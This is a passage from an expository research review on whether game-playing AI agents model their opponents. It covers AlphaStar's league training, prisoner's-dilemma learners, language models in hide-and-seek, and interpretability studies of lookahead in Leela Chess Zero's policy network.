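- A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that it had forgotten how to beat.
- A main exploiter mostly played the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation network.
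- A league exploiter played frozen players from the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat.

When a main agent played a frozen opponent, the league weighted the choice toward opponents that still won. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favors hard opponents more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favors even matches, because an agent learns little from games it nearly always loses. With p = 2 and three possible opponents, the two rules would divide the games like this:

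| Agent's chance of winning | Share of games, favoring hard opponents | Share of games, favoring even matches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The rule for hard opponents pushes a main agent to beat every opponent, not just to win often on average. An agent could have a high average win rate and still lose reliably to a rare strategy.

In a smaller test without exploiters, pure self-play produced nearly as high a skill rating as a mix of self-play and weighted opponents (1519 against 1540). But the self-play agent won an average of only 46% of games against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, compared with about 70% for the mix. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

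A league does not automatically produce varied opponents, though. *TStarBot-X* rebuilt AlphaStar's league with far less computing power, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built few types of unit. *TStarBot-X* then added exploiters that started from networks trained on human games with particular units or strategies, so much of the variety came from human games. It also made other changes, such as using rules to teach the main agent basic game logic. The resulting agent beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

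### One policy for everyone, or one for each opponent

AlphaStar's network has a memory and receives everything the agent has observed since the start of the game, so it could in principle adapt to its opponent. But the league doesn't require this. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) explains how a varied population can instead lead to a single strong policy.

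Czarnecki and colleagues imagine that a game's strategies fall into levels of skill. Every strategy beats all those on lower levels, but strategies on the same level can beat one another in cycles. For example, one level might consist of three novices who beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that trains only against the "rock" novice can win by becoming the "paper" novice, which makes it no more skilled. To beat all three, it must move up a level, because each novice loses to one of the others. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training agents to beat every member of a population keeps making progress if the population has at least as many members as there are strategies on the lowest level that any member occupies.

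They also expected the cycles to shrink near the top, where skill matters more than style, and found this pattern in nine real games. In such a game, a league's final agent can play every opponent the same way and still win.

Another of their results shows that identifying an opponent and playing well are separate abilities. They proved that one can write 47 tic-tac-toe strategies with any desired pattern of wins and losses among them. Players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following while the result is still open, and then play out the agreed result. These players recognize each other's strategies perfectly, but most of them play weakly.

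Telling a robust policy from an adaptive one is difficult in StarCraft because any competent player responds to the units it sees. A robust policy will build anti-aircraft defenses when it spots aircraft, whoever sent them. A better test would use two opponents with different habits and compare games in which the agent's current view is the same but the opponents' earlier actions differed. If the agent's play depends on those earlier actions, it is adapting to the opponent as well as to the position. Experimenters could also swap the agent's memory between two games and see whether it starts playing as if it faced the other opponent. Neither test would be conclusive if the earlier actions also revealed something about the hidden part of the map, so experimenters would have to match what the agent could infer about that part too.

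AlphaStar's published results don't show whether it works out whom it is playing with during a game. Its main agents got better against held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies, but a policy would improve in that way whether or not it identified its opponents. In the official tests, where AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, it played under an anonymous account and did not know who its opponents were. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play. Capture the Flag agents from a varied population kept to their usual routes even while human testers exploited them.

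AlphaStar's designers also gave the learning process information that an opponent model would otherwise have to supply. During training, a separate part of the network estimated who was winning, using both the agent's and the opponent's observations. In a smaller test against fixed opponents, adding the opponent's observations raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. The designers removed this estimator before the agent played people. Hidden information about the opponent therefore greatly helped training, but the result doesn't show that the playing network learned to infer it.

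### Unlabeled opponents in the prisoner's dilemma

Weis and colleagues used a much simpler game, 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which adapting to the opponent is clearly worthwhile. In each round, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

A learning agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated opponent. Like the policies that LOLA trained, each random opponent consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner sees the moves so far but gets no label for the kind of opponent it is playing.

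A simplified case shows why the best response depends on the opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p if the agent has just cooperated and with probability q if it has just defected. Steady cooperation earns the agent an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per round, and steady defection earns 2q. Cooperation is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.5, which happens for one in eight random pairs of p and q. An agent that couldn't tell opponents apart would therefore do best to defect against all of them. Telling them apart would let it earn more by cooperating with the few that, like tit-for-tat, reward it for cooperating.

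The learners trained in this mixed pool came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then changed the setup in two ways, and the learners ended up defecting in both cases. In the first, two learners trained only with each other. In the second, the learners still trained in the mixed pool but received a label at the start of each episode. The label listed a random opponent's five probabilities, or contained only zeros if the opponent was another learner.

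The extra information made the outcome worse for both players because a labeled agent doesn't have to learn from the game whom it is facing. It can choose its response to a random opponent from the label, and the zeros let it treat games against learners as a separate problem. A pair of labeled learners is then in much the same position as a pair that trained alone. Both versions used the same kinds of opponents, so the comparison is good evidence that cooperation depended on the agents having to infer who their opponents were.

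### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out why inference led to cooperation, the researchers trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against random opponents. Within an episode, it quickly moved toward the best response to the opponent it faced.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An extortionist makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the benefit. For example, suppose it cooperates 70% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. The other player earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so an adaptive player learns to cooperate. The extortionist then earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get if both always cooperated. Extortion works only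 on a player that adapts, since an opponent that always defects would give the extortionist nothing.

In the third stage, two extortionists trained against each other. Each faced an opponent that rewarded cooperation and punished defection, so each shifted toward cooperation during an episode. Training then reinforced the shift, and the agents became more cooperative from one episode to the next.

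All of this can happen at once in the mixed pool. Random opponents keep the learners adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Partway through training, the learners tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more later. They mostly defected against random opponents that did not play like tit-for-tat. The learners thus shaped their opponents' behavior without a built-in formula for doing so or separate learning speeds.

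The evidence for the middle steps is weaker for A2C, a standard model-free method and one of the two learning algorithms. When a new A2C agent trained against a frozen one, it earned about 1.25 points per round, compared with about 0.9 for the other algorithm. Its play was irregular, which the researchers think may reflect a complex adversarial strategy instead of ordinary extortion. It may have found a quirk of the frozen agent's network, much as the adversary did with KataGo. When two such agents then trained together, they moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. But in the mixed pool, A2C agents converged to cooperation.

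### Planning with and without simulated rounds

The other algorithm, predictive policy improvement, is the one with built-in lookahead. Before choosing an action, the agent uses its predictive network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward Q that would follow from each action. It then adjusts the probability that the network already assigns to the action:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(0.01 × Q)

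The simulated opponent's moves depend on the history, so the agent evaluates its options using what it has inferred about this opponent. The agent meets all three conditions for planning because its designers built it to. They also trained the network to predict 200,000 games between random opponents before it played any games of its own, so its ability to recognize opponents didn't come from reward alone.

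Simulation changes each of the agent's choices only slightly. If the network gives both actions a probability of 50% and the simulations put cooperation 10 points ahead, the agent cooperates with probability e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 52.5%. Even a lead of 45 points, the most that 15 rounds allow, raises the probability only to 61%. Larger changes build up over 30 phases, because the researchers retrain the network on the new games in each phase and the next phase starts from the retrained network. Much of the finished agent's behavior therefore comes from past planning that training has built into the network.

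The A2C agent has no such simulator, only a recurrent network that carries memory from round to round. It still learned to adapt to random opponents and to cooperate in the mixed pool, so neither ability requires explicit lookahead. Its network may have learned to look ahead internally, or it may just as well have learned to estimate the opponent's type and apply a stored response.

If an agent responds correctly to opponents that look alike, its memory must hold at least some information about them. For example, after a run of mutual cooperation, the agent can tell tit-for-tat from an unconditional cooperator only by defecting as a test, as in the ten-round game, and it has to remember how the opponent replied.

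Weis and colleagues measured choices and rewards, and report no probes or interventions on either agent's activations. They could have recorded an A2C agent's memory during a game against tit-for-tat and inserted it into the agent during a game against an unconditional cooperator. If the memory contains an opponent model that the agent uses, the agent should cooperate at first, then change its behavior as it receives evidence about the new opponent. Showing lookahead would also require finding the network's internal predictions of later rounds and changing them.

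### Unfamiliar teammates

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for cooperative play. It uses a harder version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only a 5-by-5 area, the recipe changes after every correct delivery, and delivering the wrong dish loses points.

They tested two methods that had helped agents adapt to new tasks when acting alone. In algorithm distillation, a network trains on records of another agent's progress from random to skilled play, in the hope that it will learn to improve in a similar way from its own recent history, without changing its weights. A decision-pretrained transformer instead learns to predict an expert's next action from examples of play on the same task.

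The training records covered 80 partners that had themselves learned by reinforcement. For testing, the researchers wrote four families of scripted partners, ranging from cooks that contributed little on their own to cooks that could do nearly everything. Each partner stayed the same for all 100 test episodes, so an adaptive agent had plenty of time to work out what it was like. These are the average scores in familiar and new kitchens:

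| Agent | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Network trained on the same records to maximize reward | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random play | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Scores did not rise over the 100 episodes. In one familiar kitchen, with the least helpful partners, algorithm distillation scored −18.0 and the transformer −23.4, while random play scored 0. Neither giving the networks up to 2,000 steps of history (20 full episodes) nor telling them the partner's actions brought consistent improvement. Larger networks scored somewhat higher but still didn't improve during play.

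Four of the six familiar kitchens could hardly have revealed adaptation. Both methods scored 40 there with the most capable partners, but random play scored between 35 and 40, so the partner was doing nearly all the work. With the two least helpful kinds of partner, both methods scored exactly 0 there. The main comparison is with random play, not with agents trained for each test partner, so it doesn't show how much a perfectly adaptive agent could have scored. The other two familiar kitchens are more informative, because neither method came close to 40 in them even with the best partners.

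Several differences could explain why adaptation appeared in the prisoner's dilemma and not in the kitchen. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues learned by playing, while the kitchen networks learned from recordings. The prisoner's dilemma agents also faced test opponents much like the random ones in training, and saw the opponent's move after every round. In the kitchen, the partners were learned in training but scripted in testing, and a cook could be out of sight for long stretches. The Overcooked agents studied by Mon-Williams and colleagues did learn about their partners during an episode, but they too had trained by playing, and their new partners differed from familiar ones only in their combination of speeds. The evidence therefore supports adaptation to a new example of a familiar kind of partner much better than adaptation to a new kind.

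### Good play and good predictions in language models

Language models can read a record of the game so far and state what they expect the opponent to do, which lets researchers check their predictions separately from their play. Language models provide weaker evidence about whether opponent models emerge from reward, because they learned from a huge amount of human writing before playing any of these games.

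In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson had language models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players simultaneously choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as repeating a choice that had just won. Others explicitly estimated what the language model would do next. The simplest of these tracked how often the model chose each place, and more advanced ones also allowed for the possibility that the model was predicting them.

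Because the researchers ran these opponents themselves, they knew each one's exact probability of choosing each place and its exact belief about the language model's next choice. They could therefore score the language model separately on earning points, predicting the opponent's choice, and reporting the opponent's belief.

Good play requires much less precision than good prediction. If an opponent will choose the left-hand place with probability 0.9, a seeker that estimates 0.51 makes the same choice as one that estimates 0.9. But the squared error of the 0.51 estimate is 0.39² = 0.15, almost as large as the 0.16 from always answering 0.5.

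The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on examples of good choices. Its share of rounds won as seeker against an advanced opponent rose from 37% to 52%. A version trained to write out its reasoning steps as well as its choice also played better, but its predictions of the opponent remained poor. The average squared error of these predictions on six recorded histories fell from 0.168 to 0.131, while always answering 0.5 would have given 0.052. The researchers read the predictions from how much confidence the model placed on each single digit, which may understate what it could have expressed in another format.

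Reinforcement learning showed a similar limit. After 600 updates, a model playing as seeker earned 38 out of a possible 50 points per match against the opponent that repeated winning choices. It earned only 1 point against an advanced opponent and lost 9 against GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model. A high score against one opponent can therefore come from a regularity that is useless against others. The model wasn't tested before this training, so the scores don't show how much it had learned.

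Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked much better, provided the model received the opponent's type and settings. Its error then fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Withholding those details on a fresh set of matches raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The researchers then continued training with the details missing from half of the examples. In tests without the details, this produced 32% less error than the same amount of training that always included them. Predictions improved for the more advanced opponents but got worse for the one that only counted past choices, so the model had not learned a general way of identifying opponents from their behavior.

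GPT-5.4 had similar trouble with inference. When it had to infer an opponent's belief from the history, its reports were less accurate than always answering 0.5 (an error of 0.027 against 0.013). When the researchers supplied the true belief, it chose the best response 96% of the time, up from 67% with its own estimate. Supplying beliefs from other moments didn't help in the same way, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief. But choosing a move from a known belief takes little reasoning in this game. If an opponent that is hiding expects the model to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, and a one-line rule is enough to exploit that.

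### Beliefs stated and beliefs acted on

Models can also fail to use what they know about others when a game requires a longer chain of actions. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed teams of language models in simulated houses. Each agent knew things that its teammates didn't, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belonged in, while only a teammate could reach it. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew.

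The study's headline result is that none of seven models could complete any of the hard tasks in three runs out of three, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. That comparison uses a stricter standard for actions than for answers. Averaging the published scores over the seven models under matching standards gives a fairer picture:

| Average over seven models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
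|---|---|---|
| Completed the task in a single run | 19% | 5% |
| Answered the belief questions in a single run | 19% | 45% |
| Completed the task in all three runs | 6% | 0% |
| Answered the belief questions in all three runs | 6% | 16% |

On the hard tasks, the gap is large by either measure. On the standard tasks, the averages are the same, and the two Gemini models completed more tasks than they answered questions about. Part of the gap on the hard tasks arises because the researchers modeled them mainly on earlier tasks that language models had failed to complete, without selecting for difficult belief questions. Completing a task also takes many steps, any of which can go wrong.

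The researchers kept only tasks that models could complete when every agent had all the information, so most failures shouldn't come from trouble moving around the house. They examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, an agent told its teammates which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a teammate to act in a room it couldn't enter.

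Neither study tested the language models that have since overtaken GPT-5.4, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The distinction between inferring a belief, stating it and acting on it should still matter for newer models, because a test of one doesn't measure the others.

### Removing a direction during live play

A language model's written description of its opponent may also differ from the information in its activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the two in repeated games by fitting linear probes for the opponent's strategy and separately asking the models to write that strategy down. The paper attributes weak play to failures to connect what models observe, believe and do.

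*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reports an intervention on two small language models while they played. It first reports that small models often played repeated games strangely. Without communication, Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions every round in 92% of its ten-round games, even in a game where one action was always better. Both players often switched together, which neither tit-for-tat nor a sensible response to the opponent would produce. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, switching across the four models in the study fell from 64% to 19% of opportunities.

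The researchers then looked for the effect of these messages inside Qwen and Falcon 3 7B. They compared the average activations after messages about mutual benefit with those after messages about putting oneself first. They made sure that each group contained equal numbers of cases in which the partner had just cooperated or defected. The difference gave them a direction d, scaled to length 1, in each layer they tested. During a new game of prisoner's dilemma, they removed that direction from the activations h every time the model chose an action:

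h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the direction in layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen still chose each action with high confidence, so it hadn't become random. Removing the direction in Falcon also caused much more switching. Removing it in early and middle layers had no clear effect in either model.

The method is more demanding than editing a single decision because each changed action became part of the history that both players saw. The experiment therefore measured how the edit affected a whole game. Later studies of opponent models could use the same method.

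However, the removed direction was not an opponent model, because it came from the wording of messages rather than the opponent's strategy. The two kinds of message also favored different actions, so the direction might represent which action to take. The 70% is also fairly close to Qwen's 85% switching rate in the prisoner's dilemma without messages. The edit may simply have stopped the message from having its usual effect. Lorè and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the effect was specific to this one.

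### Predicting the reply to a chosen move

The hide-and-seek forecasts don't test whether a model can predict an opponent's reply to each move it is considering, because both players choose at the same time and the forecast concerns only the current round.

Tests with people rarely do so either. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, searched 113 works on predicting other agents for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose a move, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a prediction of that response. They found none in the 25 papers on language models. Among the main experiments of the 106 works they could classify, two qualified, one on a tutoring game and one on trust in robots. Their search was not exhaustive, so other examples may exist.

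Predicting what happens next in recorded conversations is not an adequate substitute. People may make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model could learn that deals follow concessions but not whether a concession would help in a different situation. Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation in which a program records its prediction for each of two messages, one that gives up an item and one that repeats the current offer with a reason, then sends one at random. To pass, the predictions must beat those of two other models, one that ignores the chosen message and one that ignores the conversation.

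Even accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a teaching policy that earned less reward. Researchers can test predictions more thoroughly with artificial opponents than with people, because they can return to exactly the same position, try each move in turn and compare every reply with the network's prediction.

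## Does a chess network look ahead through its opponent's replies?

In chess, researchers can set up any position, find the best line of play with a strong engine, and check whether a network's activations contain that line. Because players alternate moves, looking ahead also means considering the opponent's replies. The most relevant studies of lookahead in networks trained by self-play all examine Leela Chess Zero. They found good evidence that the network represents its own later moves, but little evidence that it uses the opponent's moves in between.

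### Leela without its search

Leela is an open-source chess program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. In ordinary play it combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, so it plans by design. To study the network by itself, researchers turn the search off and use only the policy network, which takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. A version playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far above the ratings of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

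The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, the squares exchange information through components called attention heads. The network finally scores each move using the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in those moves, and used this guess to decide where to look.

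They also retrained the network slightly so that it needs only the current position, not the seven before it. It plays as well as before but has no record of how its opponent has been playing, so any opponent model it has must be a general model of how a player would reply.

### Patching one position

These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

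In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king on h8. Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn. This clears the pawn from the h-column, so White's rook can move to h4 and give checkmate along that column.

Activation patching is an intervention that shows where in the network the information behind a choice sits. For this puzzle it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position.
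2. Run it again on an altered position in which h6 is occupied. This blocks the rook's path to the king, so the knight sacrifice fails.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the second run, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

A large fall means that the replaced activations held something the network needed, and that this differed between the two positions. The square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer:

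| Layers | Square with the largest effect | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two positions differ only here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook gives mate here on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands here on the first move |

The effects of h6 and g6 follow from how the experiment and the network work. The effect of h4 is the new finding, because the rook doesn't reach that square until two moves later.

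### 22,500 hard puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They used a much weaker chess network to select the ones most likely to require lookahead. It has 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million for Leela's. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
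- Leela's network gave each of them at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first two conditions select positions where Leela's network finds what the weak one misses. The third makes the line predictable. If Black had several good replies, White's follow-up would depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could reliably predict it from the starting position. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered positions, looking for small changes that reversed Leela's choice but barely affected the weak network's output.

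In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

These figures are for unusually tactical positions. In a blog post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) writes that the same mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

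### How a later move affects an earlier one

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between their squares. Each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square takes from each other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, one head in the twelfth layer had a much larger effect than any other. They then zeroed only the weight that lets the first move's target square draw on the third move's (in the example, g6 drawing on h4). In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

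Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. In puzzles whose third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. Across the piece types, such blocks lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece would do once it arrived, which is part of evaluating a plan. According to the conference version of the paper, the same interventions also lower the network's estimate of its chance of winning. Jenner and colleagues expected this because both outputs share most of their layers.

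Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square y a score that combines the activations there, h_y, with those on the first move's target square, h₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

Training the probe fits two matrices, U and V, and a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The trained probe picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Accuracy could be this high only because the selection had kept only puzzles with one predictable line.

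### The opponent's reply

Those results all concern the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for a similar effect from the second move, the opponent's reply, and didn't find one.

Part of the difficulty is that the opponent's reply often targets the same square as the move before it. In the example, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, so patching g6 can't show which of the two moves the network stores on that square. The two moves share a target in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, because the weak network tends to miss sacrifices.

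In the other 17% of puzzles, the reply has its own square, and patching that square still had no comparable effect. But the evidence for lookahead is weaker overall in these puzzles. The important weight in the twelfth-layer head mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so the clearest results come from sacrifices that the opponent captures at once.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran the same kinds of test on longer lines. The network's choice of first move also depended on the target squares of the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh (the player's third and fourth turns). The seventh move seemed to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The twelfth-layer head also carried information back from these later moves. Which moves it responded to depended more on whether they shared squares than on how far ahead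 they were.

Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves shared a target square, to separate out the opponent's replies that had their own square. These replies, the second and fourth moves, did not play what Cruz calls a "significant direct role" in any of the groups. Yet probes could recover the opponent's moves from the network's activations with high accuracy.

A probe on a random network also did fairly well for the second move, so some of that information is easy to get from the board itself. The fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth, but a network working through the line one move at a time would have to predict the opponent's fourth move before choosing its own fifth. Perhaps the fifth move was often good against several replies, in which case the network could represent it without predicting which one would come.

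Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. There is less evidence for this than for the basic effect, since the largest group in this analysis had 111 puzzles.

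However, the two lines begin with different moves by the player. Cruz kept only puzzles in which the network gave the opponent's reply in each line a probability of at least 70%, so the experiment never compared two replies to the same move. A tree search has to compare the player's possible moves and also the opponent's possible replies to each one.

### Why the reply might not show up

Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reply was usually obvious, because they selected positions where the player's moves were hard for the weak network and the reply was easy. If the network can get the reply from a simple rule, such as "the pawn takes the knight", it may not need to store the reply in a specific place, or may store it in several places, so that patching one has little effect. Tests on obvious replies could therefore miss an ability that the network would need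 when the reply is less obvious.

The second explanation is that the measure looks for the wrong change. A move is only as good as the opponent's best reply allows. If W(m, r) is the player's chance of winning after move m and reply r, then against a perfect opponent the move is worth

min over r of W(m, r)

Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, one that leaves the player with an 80% chance of winning and another that leaves a 95% chance. A good opponent chooses the first, so the move gives the player an 80% chance. If an experimenter erases that reply from the network's calculation, the move appears to give a 95% chance. The move's log odds should then rise or stay the same, so a test for a fall in log odds will miss the effect.

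I don't think this explanation covers every case. In the example, the rook gives mate only because the pawn has left the h-column to take the knight. If the network failed to account for the capture, it should also miss the mate and rate the knight sacrifice lower. The explanation works better when the player's follow-up would succeed against any reply.

Patching could also miss a representation of the reply, because it transfers only what differs between the two positions. Black's pawn can take the knight on g6 whether or not h6 is occupied, so activations that represent the capture could be the same in both runs. Swapping them would then change nothing, even if the network relied on them heavily. This may be common, because the researchers chose changes that barely affected the weak network, which could already find the reply.

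We can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right, but together the explanations make the missing effect weak evidence that the network ignores replies. Jenner's post also gives a hint that the network does consider them. It mentions an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though the team never studied it systematically. Together with Cruz's probes, this supports the weakest of the four claims about opponent models, that the information can be decoded, but nobody has shown that the network's choice of move depends on it.

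A better test would use positions where the opponent has two plausible replies that call for different follow-ups. The experimenter would edit the activations to replace one reply with the other, then use a probe to see whether the represented third move changes to match. This avoids the problem with the second explanation because the result doesn't depend on whether the first move looks better or worse.

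### Lookahead or a remembered pattern

A commenter on Jenner's post proposed that the network recognizes patterns that span several moves instead of looking ahead. It could have learned that putting a knight on g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-column. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4. The network would then need information about h4 to choose its first move, so patching h4 would disrupt that choice even if the network had never represented the rook going there.

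This account would also explain the missing reply. A stored pattern already reflects the pawn's coming capture, so the network wouldn't have to represent that capture when it chooses its move.

Jenner replied that simple pattern recognition and general lookahead are two ends of a spectrum, and guessed that Leela's network is somewhere in the middle. The best evidence against the purely pattern-based account is that the same attention heads do similar work across many different positions. Cruz's finding that one head serves several future moves is further evidence against it. But a network could build its patterns out of shared parts, and Cruz accepts that the results can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The commenter suggested training the network to predict forced checkmates, leaving out those that use one tactical pattern, while still teaching it which moves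 to play in those positions. A network that looks ahead could still find the omitted mates by following its own moves, whereas one that relies on patterns should miss them.

### Right answers that later layers override

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) read out the network's move rankings after each layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using selection rules like those of the original study.

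The lookahead tests gave similar results when repeated on these puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. In one example, zeroing the important weight in the twelfth-layer head lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The late layers seem to favor safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. To test whether this preference caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random changes helped much less.

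This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering restores an answer that lookahead had found. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had previously solved. Part of the effect must therefore be a general push toward aggressive moves, which are often right in puzzles.

A more direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of lookahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Zeroing the single weight in the twelfth-layer head knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers zeroed all the head's other weights. They treat 29.9% as a lower bound because the information can travel by other routes. So the correct move's top ranking depended on lookahead in a substantial minority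 of these puzzles, and perhaps in more.

In forgotten puzzles, the network gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. If it had followed the line to its end and given the result full weight, the first figure should have been much higher. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the moves the network would actually play, which miss the win. Either way, representing a winning line didn't lead the network to rate the position as won.

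The steering experiment doesn't show whether the network predicts the opponent's reply, even though it involves the opponent's threats. The researchers measured threats with a formula that an older chess program uses to score features of the board. Changing the weight the network gives those features is different from changing which reply it predicts.

### An opponent that is a copy of the player

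Even if a better experiment showed that the network looks ahead through its opponent's replies, the network still might not have a model of any player but itself.

In Leela's self-play games, the input always shows the board from the point of view of the player to move, with the pieces labeled as that player's own or the opponent's. The network therefore learns one way of choosing moves for both White and Black. As in KataGo's search, the natural prediction of the opponent's reply is the move the network would choose itself, so a model of the opponent would be the same as a model of itself.

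The puzzles can't separate them either, because they count the best reply as correct, which any strong player would tend to find. A network could pass every test so far by assuming that its opponent plays well.

To test whether a network models its opponent or just assumes the opponent will play as it would, an experimenter could train it against an opponent with a known quirk, such as declining sacrifices whenever the rules allow it. If probes and edits showed that the network expected this opponent to decline sacrifices that the network itself would accept, it would have a model of a player other than itself.

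### A network trained to imitate a search

Leela's network also learned from the results of an explicit tree search. For each position in the training games, the search explored possible continuations, using a network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. It passed those estimates back up the tree, reversing their sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Training then pushed the policy network to match the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search spent 700 of 800 visits on one move, the target for that move would be 87.5%. The version in these studies learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

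The designers trained the network on the output of a search that looks ahead, so the network's own lookahead may be a compressed copy of what the search did, even though they didn't build lookahead into it. Each training target summarizes a calculation through many replies, which is much more informative than just the game's result.

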